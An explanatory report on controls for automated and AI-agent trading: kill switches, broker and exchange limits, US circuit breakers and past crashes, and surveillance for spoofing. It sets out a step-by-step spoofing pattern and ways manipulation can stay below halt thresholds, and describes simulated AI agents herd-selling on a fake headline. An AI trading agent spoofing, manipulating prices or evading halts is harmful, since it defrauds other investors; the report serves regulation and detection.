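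Citigroup's software issued 284 alerts about unusually large orders within six seconds. The team that normally monitored these alerts was on leave. The team covering for it did not escalate them, and instead called trading desks and read newswires to find out why the market had fallen. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024), a third team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

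The trader noticed an unexpected position at 09:07, about ten minutes after trading began, and cancelled the orders at 09:10:30 after several attempts. One European share index had meanwhile fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the two regulators together fined it £61.6 million. The Prudential Regulation Authority also found that the firm had tested its systems one at a time and never followed an order through all of them. Doing so could have revealed the missing limit.

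### What a kill switch must do

RTS 6 defines kill functionality narrowly, as the ability to cancel unexecuted orders. Stopping a faulty agent safely takes more than that:

1. Detect unusual orders, positions or losses.
2. Decide whether to stop the agent.
3. Cancel its open orders on every venue.
4. Block new orders.
5. Deal with its remaining position and any hedges, which are trades meant to offset the risk of that position.

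Software can detect a problem, cancel orders and block new ones within seconds, but a person may need much longer to decide whether to stop trading. At both firms, warning signs appeared long before anyone stopped the trading. People hesitate partly because a broker that switches off its router also stops serving customers whose orders are fine, and whoever made the decision may have to justify a false alarm.

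Looking for the cause before stopping the router can cost far more than stopping it first. Knight lost an average of about $10 million a minute while the router ran. Suppose a manager had seen only a 10% chance of a serious fault and needed five minutes to investigate. The expected cost of waiting would have been 10% × $10 million × 5, or $5 million. The manager should have stopped the router first unless a short shutdown would have cost more than that. Nobody at Knight knew the rate of loss at the time, which is a good reason to set the rule in advance.

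A firm can set a loss or position limit that stops trading automatically. It can also authorise a particular person to stop trading before the limit is reached, without first finding the cause or asking permission. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, but not for the router. A limit that is too sensitive causes false halts, which stop legitimate trades.

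Agents may act too quickly for a person to decide whether to stop them. In Wang and Saxena's simulation, most agents had sold within about eight minutes of the fake headline. Citigroup's trader needed about ten minutes just to notice the mistake. An automatic limit could take effect while the agents were still selling, and a person could then decide when to let them resume.

A kill switch must cancel an agent's orders and block new ones at almost the same time. If the agent still has market access after its orders are cancelled, it may place them again. The firm also needs to know which agent placed each order, as RTS 6 requires, or it may have to cancel everyone's orders to stop one agent.

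A kill switch does not undo completed trades. Knight's router had already built up billions of dollars of unwanted positions by the time it stopped. Selling such positions immediately can push prices down further. In the simulated crash, stopping the agents worked far better than automatic stop-loss sales.

Cancelling the wrong order can also leave a position without its hedge. Suppose an agent buys $100,000 of one bank's shares and places an order to short $100,000 of another's, so that a fall in all bank shares would cost its owner little. If the kill switch cancels only the short sale, a 5% fall in bank shares costs the owner $5,000.

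Citigroup made a similar mistake in May 2018, although no kill switch was involved. It was supposed to buy and sell the same 3.5 million shares at the closing price, but the exchange rejected both orders as too large. Staff resubmitted part of the purchase and did not notice until after the closing auction that the sale had also been rejected. The purchase pushed up the closing price, the shares fell back the next morning, and Citigroup lost $2.7 million.

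RTS 6 requires firms to plan how they will manage positions after a shutdown and to test the plan every year. For an agent with both long and short positions, the firm should specify in the plan who may complete a missing hedge while the agent remains blocked.

### Who should hold the switch

The owner, the broker and the exchange can each stop an agent, but they have different information and powers.

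| Who holds the switch | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Knows the agent's purpose and its positions at other firms | May be asleep, slow to act or dishonest |
| Broker | Can reject orders before they reach the market | May not know about hedges held elsewhere |
| Exchange | Sees orders from many brokers | Usually does not know the owner's purpose, and controls only its own market |

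The broker is the best place for a compulsory kill switch because it can stop orders without relying on the agent or its owner, and it knows which customer placed them. Owners still need their own switch because they can recognise a bad trade too small to trigger the broker's limits. Both switches should work regardless of the language model's output.

An exchange is better suited to stopping a broker whose own controls have failed. The UK's standard for trading venues, the FCA's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017), covers limits on orders per second, which an exchange can apply to a single member. Cutting off a whole broker because of one agent would also stop its other customers from trading, so it should be a last resort.

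### New guidance on agents

FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, has become more specific about how its members should control agents. In December 2025 it told them that autonomous agents might need new kinds of oversight, including restrictions on system access, according to Sidley's *FINRA Issues 2026 Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025). Its next annual report, published on 7 December 2026, suggests practices that include detailed activity logs, clear authority to shut an agent down, and no access to trading, payment or account-modification systems, according to Almazora's *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny* (2026).

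Taken literally, that last suggestion would rule out trading agents, although FINRA's *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (January 2026) describes "trade execution agents" that generate strategies and carry out transactions with varying levels of human oversight. Brokers may still allow such agents if they comply with existing rules, because the new practices are suggestions. FINRA's *Types of AI Agents* (2026) says that its observations create no new legal requirements and that FINRA's rules are meant to apply whatever technology a firm uses.

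The guidance also does not suit agents that customers connect to their own accounts well. A broker can block its own office agent from the trading system, but customers connect agents to Robinhood so that the agents can trade. For these agents, FINRA's advice on logs and shutdown authority is more useful than a ban on access.

In the UK, the FCA's Mills Review found no need to rush out new rules, so RTS 6 remains the central standard for investment firms' trading algorithms. But a senior director at the US broker TradeStation argues in *AI's Next Flash Crash?* that brokers should update their controls before the market forces them to (Dempster, 2026).

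### Many small orders within their limits

Broker limits do little when the danger comes from many accounts. In the earlier example, 2,000 agents together sell $10 million of one stock. If they were spread equally over 20 brokers, each broker would receive only $500,000 of orders and would have little of its own money at risk.

Criminals already spread trades across other people's accounts. Almazora reports that they increasingly use stolen logins belonging to brokers' representatives to inflate the prices of small-company shares or thinly traded options. Each login gives access to every account the representative handles. FINRA does not attribute these schemes to AI agents, but the schemes show why a limit on each account is not enough, even when all the accounts are at one firm.

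Orders can also be manipulative without being large or badly priced. A spoofer's buy orders might all pass the checks on price, size and credit, and so might the quotes of two colluding market makers. RTS 6 therefore requires firms to set limits on orders and also to monitor trading for signs of manipulation.

A broker could reduce the risk from its customers' agents by adding up their orders in each stock. If the agents suddenly tried to sell far more of a stock than usual, the broker could delay some of the orders or ask the agents' owners to confirm them. The Market Access Rule already allows for limits by security where appropriate, although its financial limits are meant to control the broker's exposure rather than prevent herding.

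If the bad news were true, customers whose orders had to wait could get a lower price than customers of other brokers. A broker would therefore have a commercial reason not to impose such delays alone, and if it did, the agents at the other 19 brokers would keep selling.

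## Exchange trading halts: how they work and what past crashes show

An exchange halt, unlike a delay at one broker, stops everyone from trading a stock. Past crashes suggest that a short pause can restore order when buyers have briefly disappeared, but halts can also distort prices if related assets keep trading or the triggers are set too close together. Because a halt responds only to price, it can limit the damage from manipulation but is not evidence that manipulation took place.

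### The two US circuit breakers

The United States has one circuit breaker for the whole stock market and another for individual stocks. The market-wide one triggers when the S&P 500 falls far enough below the previous day's close. *Stock Market Circuit Breakers*, a page on the SEC's investor website, gives three thresholds. The index levels in the table assume a previous close of 6,000.

| Fall in the S&P 500 | Index level | Before 3:25 p.m. | From 3:25 p.m. |
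|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 5,580 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 13% | 5,220 | Trading stops for 15 minutes | No halt |
| 20% | 4,800 | Trading ends for the day | Trading ends for the day |

Limit Up-Limit Down applies to one stock at a time. The website of the LULD Plan, the agreement under which the exchanges run the system, describes four steps:

1. The reference price is the average price of trades over the previous five minutes. It changes only when the new average is at least 1% away from the old one, and each reference price lasts at least 30 seconds.
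2. The price band extends 5% above and below the reference price for stocks in the S&P 500 and Russell 1000 indexes, and 10% for most others. Stocks priced at $3 or less have wider bands.
3. Nobody can trade below the band. When the lowest offer to sell falls to the bottom of the band, the stock enters a limit state. Trading returns to normal if buyers take all the shares on offer at that price, or sellers cancel, within 15 seconds.
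4. Otherwise the stock's main exchange pauses trading for five minutes, and it can extend the pause by another five.

The SEC's *Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2019) made the limit up-limit down system permanent after a six-year pilot. It cites research in which over 90% of limit states ended within five seconds, so few led to a pause. SEC economists found, with some methods, that the system reduced extreme temporary price swings compared with the simpler pauses it replaced. Another analysis found more pauses and cancelled trades in smaller stocks, but this may be due to faulty reference prices, which the exchanges later corrected.

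A stock can also lose its buyers without entering a limit state. If the best offer to buy is below the band while the lowest offer to sell is still inside it, no trade can happen and the 15-second clock doesn't start. The exchange may then declare a pause at its discretion.

### A fast fall and a slow one

Suppose a large company's stock has traded at $100 for five minutes, so the bottom of its band is $95. A wave of selling takes the price to $95 in 20 seconds. If trades arrive evenly, the five-minute average is still about $99.80. That is less than 1% below the $100 reference price, so the band does not move. Sellers keep offering shares at $95 for another 15 seconds, and the exchange pauses trading 35 seconds after the fall began.

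Now suppose the same stock falls by $1 a minute for ten minutes.

| Minutes since the fall began | Price | Reference price | Bottom of the band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 2 | $98 | $100.00 | $95.00 |
| 4 | $96 | $99.00 | $94.05 |
| 6 | $94 | $97.03 | $92.18 |
| 8 | $92 | $95.10 | $90.34 |
| 10 | $90 | $93.21 | $88.55 |

The stock loses twice as much as in the fast fall, but the exchange never pauses it, because the reference price follows the market price down. A burst of trading at the lower prices would pull the reference price down even sooner, since each trade counts equally in the average. The same weakness explains why Limit Up-Limit Down never paused trading in the headline crash that Wang and Saxena simulated.

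### The crash of 6 May 2010

Regulators developed Limit Up-Limit Down in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index fell about 9%. Staff of the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US futures regulator, published their findings that September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects the official documents.

According to the staff findings quoted in *The Flash Crash*, by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, a mutual fund group started an automated program at 2:32 p.m. to sell 75,000 E-mini futures worth about $4.1 billion. These contracts follow the S&P 500. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Heavier trading therefore made it sell faster, even if the extra trades came from a panic.

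By 2:45:28 p.m. the program had sold about 35,000 contracts, and the order book held buy orders for fewer than 1,050, less than 1% of the amount that morning. *Statement of Craig S. Donohue* (2010), by the head of the futures exchange's parent company, reports that the price then dropped 12.75 points in half a second. The last six points took five milliseconds, as stop-loss orders for about 400 contracts reached the market.

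The exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds. Unlike a price band, the pause was triggered by waiting stop-loss orders that would have moved the price by more than the contract's six-point limit if executed. Traders could still place and cancel orders during the pause, and an auction set the reopening price. The price reopened slightly higher and rose by more than 40 points in three minutes.

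The timing suggests that the pause helped, since it stopped a chain of automatic sales and gave buyers time to return. But this is only one case, and Donohue had a commercial interest in crediting his company's software. Prices had also fallen far enough by then to attract buyers without a pause. A joint advisory committee to the two regulators thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news, according to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*. Five seconds would certainly be too short for language-model traders that take minutes to make each decision.

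Many stocks kept falling after the futures recovered. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., over 20,000 trades in more than 300 securities took place at prices at least 60% away from their 2:40 levels. Accenture shares traded for one cent. The New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) had slowed its own trading in some stocks, and Donohue argues that orders moved to other venues with fewer buyers. His times fit this account for Accenture and Procter & Gamble, which hit their lows after the NYSE slowed trading in them, but not for his third example, 3M, which hit its low almost five minutes before the slowdown.

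The market-wide circuit breaker did not trigger because the Dow fell by just under 10%, and at that time of day only a 20% fall would have halted trading.

Researchers still disagree about how much the fund's selling mattered. *High Frequency Trading and Mini Flash Crashes* (2012) reports the data firm Nanex's objections that the program never traded against existing buy orders and that it made most of its sales after the price had hit bottom. The staff figures support the objection about timing, since about 40,000 of the 75,000 contracts remained unsold at 2:45. But the 35,000 already sold were a very large amount for 13 minutes. Albert Menkveld and Bart Zhou Yueshen examined the seller's trades and found that half of its orders were market orders, which contradicts Nanex's claim that it never traded against existing buy orders.

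Menkveld and Yueshen blame a break in the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally buy an asset where it is cheap and sell it where it is expensive, which lets a seller in one market reach buyers in another. Yueshen writes in INSEAD Knowledge's *Warning Tremors Before a Flash Crash* that prices in different venues drifted apart just before the crash, and that the stocks where this happened first crashed first. He estimates that the fund lost between $98.6 million and $229.8 million by selling while the links were broken, and calls the fund a victim of the crash. WatersTechnology's *(Still) Deconstructing the Flash Crash* quotes another study, which found that an unsettled market and the size and method of the fund's selling were together enough to explain the crash. Prosecutors later charged a trader with spoofing on the day of the crash.

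High-frequency traders probably did not start the crash. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these traders followed price changes in the same way during the crash as in the three days before it. But they and the other short-term market makers never held more than 6,000 contracts combined, 8% of what the fund wanted to sell. Firms that trade constantly in normal conditions may therefore absorb very little of a large sale, which would also be a danger if many AI agents sold together.

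### Exchange-traded funds on 24 August 2015

The new single-stock system faced its first severe test on 24 August 2015. Exchange-traded funds (ETFs) hold a collection of assets, often all the stocks in an index, and their shares trade like stocks. When a fund's share price falls below the value of its assets, arbitrageurs normally buy the shares and sell the assets, which brings the two prices back together.

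That morning the arbitrage failed. InvestSMART reports that the S&P 500 fell by at most 5.3% in the first minutes, while a $65 billion fund that tracks it fell by as much as 26%. The system paused trading 1,278 times, and 1,058 of those pauses were in 327 funds and similar products, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. That is an average of about three pauses for each affected product.

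One explanation is that arbitrageurs did not know what the funds were worth. The NYSE's own safeguards kept nearly half of the stocks the funds held from trading at the exchange's opening. Shelly Antoniewicz, a fund industry economist, told the trade body ICI that arbitrage breaks down when prices for a fund's holdings are unavailable or uncertain. This cannot be the whole explanation, because a large fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung sharply even though all Nasdaq-listed stocks opened on time.

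Pauses may also have discouraged the traders who were supposed to restore prices. The brokerage executive Eric Noll testified that market makers often stayed out of the auctions that restarted trading, according to SIFMA's *SEC Investor Advisory Committee meeting*. According to InvestmentNews' *ETF scrutiny continues after chaos of Aug. 24*, another market participant complained that five minutes was too short for prices to settle, so exchanges soon halted some thinly traded funds again.

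Gerig and Murphy (2016), in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, compared 926 funds to find out why some paused and others did not. They divided the funds into four equal groups on each measure and compared the top group with the bottom one:

| Measure | How much likelier a pause was in the top group |
|---|---|
| How closely the fund normally followed the S&P 500 | 21 times |
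| Increase in trading volume that morning | 7 times |
| Fall in the number of shares on offer in the order book | 5 times |

A fund's size and usual trading volume did not predict whether its trading paused. Gerig and Murphy suggest that investors who wanted to quickly reduce their exposure to US shares all sold the same kind of fund. Agents with similar instructions might do the same, and even large, normally liquid funds could then run short of buyers. The study uses pauses as a sign of extreme price movement, so it does not show whether pauses made that movement worse.

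In November 2017 the exchanges changed the rules so that no venue may resume trading in a paused stock until the stock's main exchange has held a reopening auction, which brings buyers and sellers together in one place. If the auction does not produce a price within the permitted range, the exchange extends the auction and gradually widens the range. The exchanges reported that the changes worked well during the volatile markets of February 2018, but there had been no other day like 24 August when the SEC approved the permanent system.

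### China in 2016 and the United States in 2020

China's market-wide circuit breaker lasted four trading days. From 4 January 2016, a move of 5% in the CSI 300 index stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a move of 7% ended trading for the day. The index reached both limits on the first day. On 7 January it fell by 5% within about 13 minutes of the opening, and it reached the 7% limit about two minutes after trading resumed. The regulator suspended the system that evening.

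The small gap between the two limits was probably a serious flaw. After the first halt, investors knew that a further fall of two percentage points would stop them from selling until the next day. In the US system, the second halt requires a further fall of six percentage points and stops trading for only 15 minutes.

The US market-wide breaker stopped trading on 9, 12, 16 and 18 March 2020, as the pandemic spread. The index never reached the 13% limit, but on three of the four days it closed below its level at the halt, including 16 March, when it lost 12%. A working group of exchanges and trading firms later concluded that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. The continued falls do not show that the halts failed, because a halt gives investors time to decide what stocks are worth, and with real bad news to respond to, they may decide on a lower price.

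### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

China's experience fits a theory known as the magnet effect, which Avanidhar Subrahmanyam set out in a 1994 model. As the price approaches a halt, investors who might have waited sell immediately for fear of losing the chance, and their selling makes the halt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues reach a similar result for investors who have bought shares with borrowed money. These investors cut their positions before a halt because they could not do so during it.

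The effect is harder to demonstrate with real data, because a price that is about to hit a limit is usually falling fast for some other reason. In *The Magnet Effect of Price Limits* (2003), Cho, Russell and colleagues used price changes over short intervals on the Taiwan Stock Exchange, where stocks could not move more than 7% in a day, to test whether prices sped up near the limit by more than their recent trend would predict. Prices did accelerate towards the upper limit, but the evidence for the lower limit was weak, so the result supports a rush to buy more than a rush to sell. Taiwan's daily limits also worked differently from a short pause in trading.

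The largest US example is from 27 October 1997, when circuit breakers stopped the whole market for the first time, according to Donohue. The Dow fell 350 points in about five hours, which triggered a half-hour halt. After trading resumed, it fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes, which ended the session. On average, the Dow fell roughly seven times as fast after the halt. Fear of a second halt may have sped up the fall, but so may the approaching close and orders that had built up during the first halt.

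The four US trading halts of March 2020 are weak evidence on whether the prospect of a halt affects how investors trade. Three of them came within about five minutes of the opening, after bad news overnight, so investors had little time to react as prices approached the limit.

AI agents could make the effect stronger or weaker. An agent that knows the threshold and is instructed to avoid being unable to sell during a halt could sell as soon as the price approaches it, and thousands of other agents could do the same. An agent that ignores the threshold would not add to the rush. Researchers could test this in a simulation by running the same agents with and without a halt, and with and without information about its threshold.

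### Why manipulation can avoid a halt or exploit it

Most manipulation moves prices too little or too slowly to trigger a halt. In the earlier worked example, twenty agents pushed a $100 stock down by $2, less than half the move needed to reach a 5% limit. An organiser who inflates a stock by 4% a day for two weeks raises its price by almost half without reaching the limit on any day.

The limits are also widest for some of the stocks that are easiest to manipulate. A $2 stock has a 20% band, so it can rise 40 cents before reaching its limit. In the last 25 minutes of the trading day, the bands double for stocks priced at $3 or less and for the largest companies. The same stock can then move 80 cents, at a time when someone might want to influence its closing price.

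A pause can help the victims of false news. The Associated Press corrected the false tweet from its hacked account in five minutes, the length of one pause, but share indexes fell only about 1%, far too little to trigger a market-wide halt. Today's system would probably have paused Emulex's shares earlier than Nasdaq did in 2000, but a five-minute pause would have helped only if someone had exposed the lie in that time. If AI agents still treated the headline as true, their sell orders would collect during the pause and reach the reopening auction together.

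A manipulator may also want a halt. Suppose someone publishes a lie about a thinly traded fund whose shares are worth $100, and other investors' sales trigger a pause. If most market makers stay out of the auction, as some did in August 2015, the manipulator might buy 10,000 shares at $92 and sell them at $100 once the lie is exposed, for a profit of $80,000. If the pause comes in the last ten minutes of the day, the exchange tries to set a final price in a closing auction instead of restarting normal trading, so other traders have fewer chances to correct a false price.

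A halt on one market can also push trading to another. Limit Up-Limit Down largely solved this problem for US stocks, because a pause applies to every US exchange and to off-exchange trading. But the pause does not automatically stop trading in other assets whose value depends on the paused stock. If an agent cannot sell a bank's shares, it may sell a fund that owns them, which pushes down the fund's price instead.

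### Night trading and crypto-assets

Limit Up-Limit Down operates only from 9:30 a.m. to 4:00 p.m., but US shares increasingly trade outside those hours. In November 2024 the SEC approved 24X, an exchange that planned to trade shares for 23 hours each weekday. There are usually fewer buyers and sellers at night, so the same number of agents could move a price further, and fewer people are awake to correct false news. Protection outside normal hours is technically possible, since by 2010 the Chicago futures exchange already prevented index futures from moving more than 5% overnight.

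Crypto-assets trade at all hours, and no circuit breaker covers every trading venue. An exchange can halt its own market, but owners can usually trade the same token on another exchange or on a blockchain venue that nobody can pause. On 10 October 2025, after President Trump threatened new tariffs on China, prices fell so quickly that trading platforms closed more than $19 billion of customers' leveraged positions in about a day, according to the data firm CoinGlass. USDe, a token meant to be worth one dollar, fell to about 65 cents on the exchange Binance while staying much closer to a dollar elsewhere.

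This resembles the failure of ETF arbitrage in 2015, although no common halt was involved. A pause on Binance alone might have protected customers from automatic sales at 65 cents. It could also have shut out arbitrageurs, whose buying there would have helped restore the token's price. A common pause would need agreement among exchanges in many countries, and venues that run entirely on a blockchain might be unable to take part.

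### A halt aimed at faulty AI models

In her June 2026 speech, Breeden asked whether markets need guardrails "analogous to circuit breakers or kill switches" in case faulty AI models cause a market meltdown. The guardrails would limit or stop trading across the whole market. She said simulations could explore the question, but did not propose a design. The simulations could also test whether markets with AI agents are already resilient enough, and whether developers could build public policy goals into the agents' objectives.

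The main argument for a new control is that a faulty model could affect customers of many brokers at once. Each broker's kill switch covers only its own customers, and an ordinary circuit breaker triggers only after a large price move and then halts trading for everyone, including investors who want to buy. A switch that blocked only the faulty agents could act earlier and leave the rest of the market open. Wang and Saxena's simulation provides some support, since freezing the agents prevented a crash that Limit Up-Limit Down did not stop.

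To use such a switch, authorities would need to know which orders come from AI. Experience with high-frequency traders suggests that this is difficult. To study the 2010 crash, Kirilenko and colleagues had to infer which accounts belonged to high-frequency traders from how much they traded and how quickly they reversed their positions. They had plenty of time and confidential records of every account on a single trading venue, yet they warn that their category may cover only some high-frequency strategies. During a crash, a supervisor would have only minutes to identify AI orders across many venues.

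Brokers could label orders from AI agents in advance, but some orders would be hard to classify under any definition. A language model may choose a trade that an ordinary algorithm then carries out, or a person may approve all of a model's suggestions without reading them. Owners would also have a reason to hide their agents if authorities could stop labeled agents from selling in a crash. The label would have to identify the underlying model as well, or the switch would stop sound models along with the faulty one.

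Even with perfect labels, the switch could remove buyers while prices are falling. In the simulated market described earlier, buyers take 80 more shares a second for each dollar that the price falls, so selling 400 shares a second lowers the price by $5. Suppose AI agents do half of the buying. If they also do three-quarters of the selling, switching them all off leaves 100 shares a second for sale and half as many buyers, and the price falls by $2.50. If they do only a quarter of the selling, 300 shares a second remain for sale, and the price falls by $7.50. By this simple formula, the switch reduces the fall only when AI agents' share of the selling is larger than their share of the buying.

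Blocking only the agents' sell orders might not avoid the problem, because a market maker that buys shares in a crash expects to sell them again and may stop buying if it cannot. Exempting market makers could keep them in the market, but it would also exempt a faulty market-making agent.

Authorities would also need a trigger. A rule based on price alone would stop agents that were selling for good reasons, such as accurate bad news. Proving that a model is faulty could take too long; Knight Capital needed about 45 minutes to stop a program on its own servers. Another option is a rule that takes effect when an unusual number of accounts using one model start selling within a few minutes. After August 2015, the NYSE's *Strengthening U.S. equity market structure to better address extreme volatility* suggested a similar approach for securities, with additional market-wide breakers based on how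 many had halted.

Brokers with dedicated agent accounts, such as Robinhood, could try this first. A trial would show how often the rule stopped agents on ordinary days and whether customers responded by moving their agents to unlabeled accounts.

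## Order records and surveillance: how coordinated manipulation is found

Manipulative orders can pass every broker limit and never trigger a halt, so brokers, exchanges and regulators search their records afterwards for signs of manipulation. Those records can show who placed the orders and who profited, but a case often takes years to build. AI agents make this harder, because order records can show that twenty accounts sold together but not whether they shared an owner, a model or a plan.

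### Who looks for manipulation

A broker can see all its own customers' orders, and an exchange can see all orders on its own market. Both run software that compares orders with known patterns of abuse and raises an alert when they match. An analyst then closes the alert or investigates further.

In the EU and the UK, market abuse law requires brokers and trading venues to tell the regulator without delay when they reasonably suspect manipulation or insider dealing. They file a suspicious transaction and order report, which can cover orders that never traded. They don't need proof, and they must not warn the customer. The FCA receives several thousand of these reports a year, most of them about insider dealing.

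The system depends on one firm having enough information to be suspicious, and there may be no such firm if the orders are spread over many brokers. US brokers also report suspicious activity, under anti-money-laundering law, but US regulators can themselves search a central database for patterns across brokers.

### The Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed the Consolidated Audit Trail, a database of orders and trades, on 26 May 2010, twenty days after the flash crash. The exchanges and FINRA, which run it jointly, reported that it was complete in July 2024. According to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026), it covers US-listed shares and options as well as shares traded over the counter. It records when a broker receives an order, where the order goes next, and every change, cancellation and trade. Software links these events, so a regulator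 can follow a 300-share order that a broker split between two exchanges, even if only 200 shares traded.

Cancellations are essential evidence of spoofing, but electronic blue sheets, an older system that regulators still use, contain only completed trades. A spoofer's small sale would look like any other in these records, and the large buy orders that helped the spoofer sell would be missing.

Each customer has a coded identifier that lets regulators follow the same customer across brokers. Under a change the SEC approved in January 2026, the database no longer has to hold names, addresses or birth years. A regulator who finds a suspicious pattern must now ask the brokers who the customer is, which slows the investigation. But a thief who broke into the database would find less personal information to steal. Atkins (2026), in *SEC Chair Says Fundamental Changes Should be Made to CAT*, counts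 the change as progress.

The database lacks several things that an investigator of AI agents would want. It excludes futures and most crypto-assets, and it doesn't contain messages between traders or the news, prompt or model behind an order.

A separate rule requires traders to identify themselves to the SEC if they trade $20 million or two million shares in a day, or ten times as much in a month. In the earlier example, 2,000 agents sold $10 million of one stock. Even if one person controlled all of them, that person would not have to do so unless the agents traded on this scale about twenty times in a month.

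The SEC expected about 58 billion records a day, but the 154 trillion events of 2024 averaged about 611 billion per trading day. The 2026 budget is about $156 million, down from the $248 million first approved for 2025 but still almost three times the original estimate.

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed taking over the database and paying for it with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information as now, according to *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs* (Randall, 2026). The proposal is open for comment until 25 January 2027, so the existing system remains in place.

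Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026) reports that firms would have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal time standards. Two brokers' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, and their records alone might not show which of two fast orders came first. An exchange's records can show the sequence if both orders reached that exchange.

### One spoofing pattern, step by step

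Suppose a stock's best offer to buy is $99.99 and its best offer to sell is $100.01. A spoofer wants to sell 500 shares for more than that.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0.0 seconds | The spoofer offers 500 shares at $100.03, a genuine order |
| 0.2 seconds | The spoofer places orders to buy 10,000 shares slightly below the best price |
| 1.0 seconds | Other traders react to the apparent demand by paying more, and one buys the 500 shares |
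| 1.1 seconds | The spoofer cancels the orders for 10,000 shares |
| 3.0 seconds | The price has returned to its old level, and the spoofer repeats the trick in reverse to buy 500 shares at $99.97 |

The profit is six cents a share, or $30. If the spoofer did this 300 times in a day, it would make $9,000 before fees.

Analysts compare several measurements to identify a spoofer, because a high cancellation rate is not enough. Market makers also cancel most of their orders, since they have to update their quotes whenever the price changes.

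| Measurement | Spoofer in the example | Typical market maker |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the orders on each side | 10,000 shares to buy, 500 to sell | Similar on both sides |
| Share of each side's orders that trade | None of the large orders, all of the small ones | Similar on both sides over a day |
| Reaction to selling 500 shares | Cancels its buy orders within 0.1 seconds | Keeps its buy orders or raises their price |
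| Pattern over time | Large orders switch sides just before each small trade | No regular link between large orders and small trades |

How a trader reacts to its own sale is especially informative. A market maker that has just sold 500 shares usually wants to replace them, so it has a reason to keep trying to buy. The spoofer never wanted the 10,000 shares it bid for, and it risks having to buy them until it cancels the orders.

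Cancelling orders after a trade can be innocent. Some market makers automatically cancel all their orders after any trade to recalculate their prices. Others cancel because the price of a related future has moved. An analyst therefore needs to see the pattern many times, including on days when nothing else explains the cancellations.

### Why most alerts can be false

Manipulation is rare compared with ordinary trading, so even an accurate rule can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a broker's customers produce a million sequences of orders a day, of which 100 are spoofing. A rule that catches 90% of the spoofing and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest would raise 90 correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones, so only about one alert in twelve would be correct.

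If the broker made the rule stricter, so that it caught 60% of the spoofing and wrongly flagged 0.01% of the rest, more than a third of the alerts would be real, but the rule would miss 40 cases a day. A firm that can afford few analysts has a reason to choose the stricter rule. Citigroup's 2022 error shows the opposite danger, because its staff had plenty of alerts but did not act on them.

Language models could help analysts read more alerts, but the evidence so far is mixed. In Ren and colleagues' ReguSim experiment, language models monitored simulated traders, relying partly on names that revealed each trader's role. When the researchers removed the names, the models' scores fell by 8 to 18 points on a 100-point scale that counts both missed cases and false alarms. A simple detector trained on labelled examples did better than the language models.

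### From an alert to linked accounts

Coordination makes spoofing harder to detect because the two halves of the pattern can come from different accounts. Suppose account A places and cancels the orders for 10,000 shares, while account B sells the 500. Account A never makes a suspicious profit, and account B never cancels anything. An investigation could proceed as follows:

1. Rebuild the order book for the seconds around the alert to see whether A's orders moved the price before B sold.
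2. Search for repeats. If A's large orders are open for 5% of the day, two or three of B's 50 sales should coincide with them by chance. If 40 do, the accounts are probably connected or reacting to the same signal.
3. Compare the accounts' owners, bank details, addresses, devices and internet connections.
4. Obtain emails, chats, recorded calls and any instructions given to trading software.
5. Follow the money, including profits in other markets and payments from B's owner to A's.
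6. Check innocent explanations, such as news, a hedge or a large index fund adjusting its holdings.

A broker can do all of this only if both accounts belong to its customers. Otherwise it can report what it knows, and a regulator has to obtain the rest. Step 5 is often the most important, because A's owner has little reason to take the risk without getting something in return.

### Three tests of the system

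The best-known cases did not depend on AI agents, but they show where surveillance succeeds and fails. Navinder Sarao traded S&P 500 futures from London. According to the CFTC's complaint, his software kept four to six very large sell orders in the order book and moved them as the price changed, so that other traders could see them but were unlikely to trade with them. On 6 May 2010, these orders put almost $200 million of selling pressure on the market for over two hours. He switched the program off about five minutes before the futures price reached its low.

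US authorities charged Sarao in April 2015, almost five years after the crash. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, admitting to at least $12.8 million in illegal gains. The exchange had questioned some of his orders before the crash, but the breakthrough came when another trader found the pattern in old order data and reported it. Good data alone did not produce a quick case. The Consolidated Audit Trail would have made little difference, because it does not cover futures.

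The second case depends on combining records from different markets. In July 2025 India's market regulator, SEBI, issued an interim order against the US trading firm Jane Street. SEBI alleged that on the morning of 17 January 2024 the firm pushed up a bank index by buying about 43.7 billion rupees of Indian bank shares and futures, while building an options position about seven times as large that would gain if the index fell. According to SEBI, the firm then sold the shares and futures, losing 616 million rupees (about $7 million) on them but making 7.35 billion (about $88 million) on the options.

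An analyst who looked only at the share trades would have seen an unsuccessful trader. SEBI began its examination after news reports that Jane Street had sued a competitor for allegedly using Jane Street's Indian options strategy. Without that lawsuit, the case might have started much later.

In an interim order, SEBI barred Jane Street from the Indian market and required it to deposit 48.4 billion rupees (about $567 million) in alleged unlawful gains. Jane Street denied manipulating the market and said its trades were ordinary arbitrage between options and shares whose prices had diverged. SEBI lifted the ban after the firm made the deposit. In September 2025 Jane Street appealed to India's Securities Appellate Tribunal, arguing that SEBI had withheld documents it needed for its defence. The order made no final finding, so it is better evidence of how a regulator interprets cross-market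 trades than of whether the firm did anything wrong.

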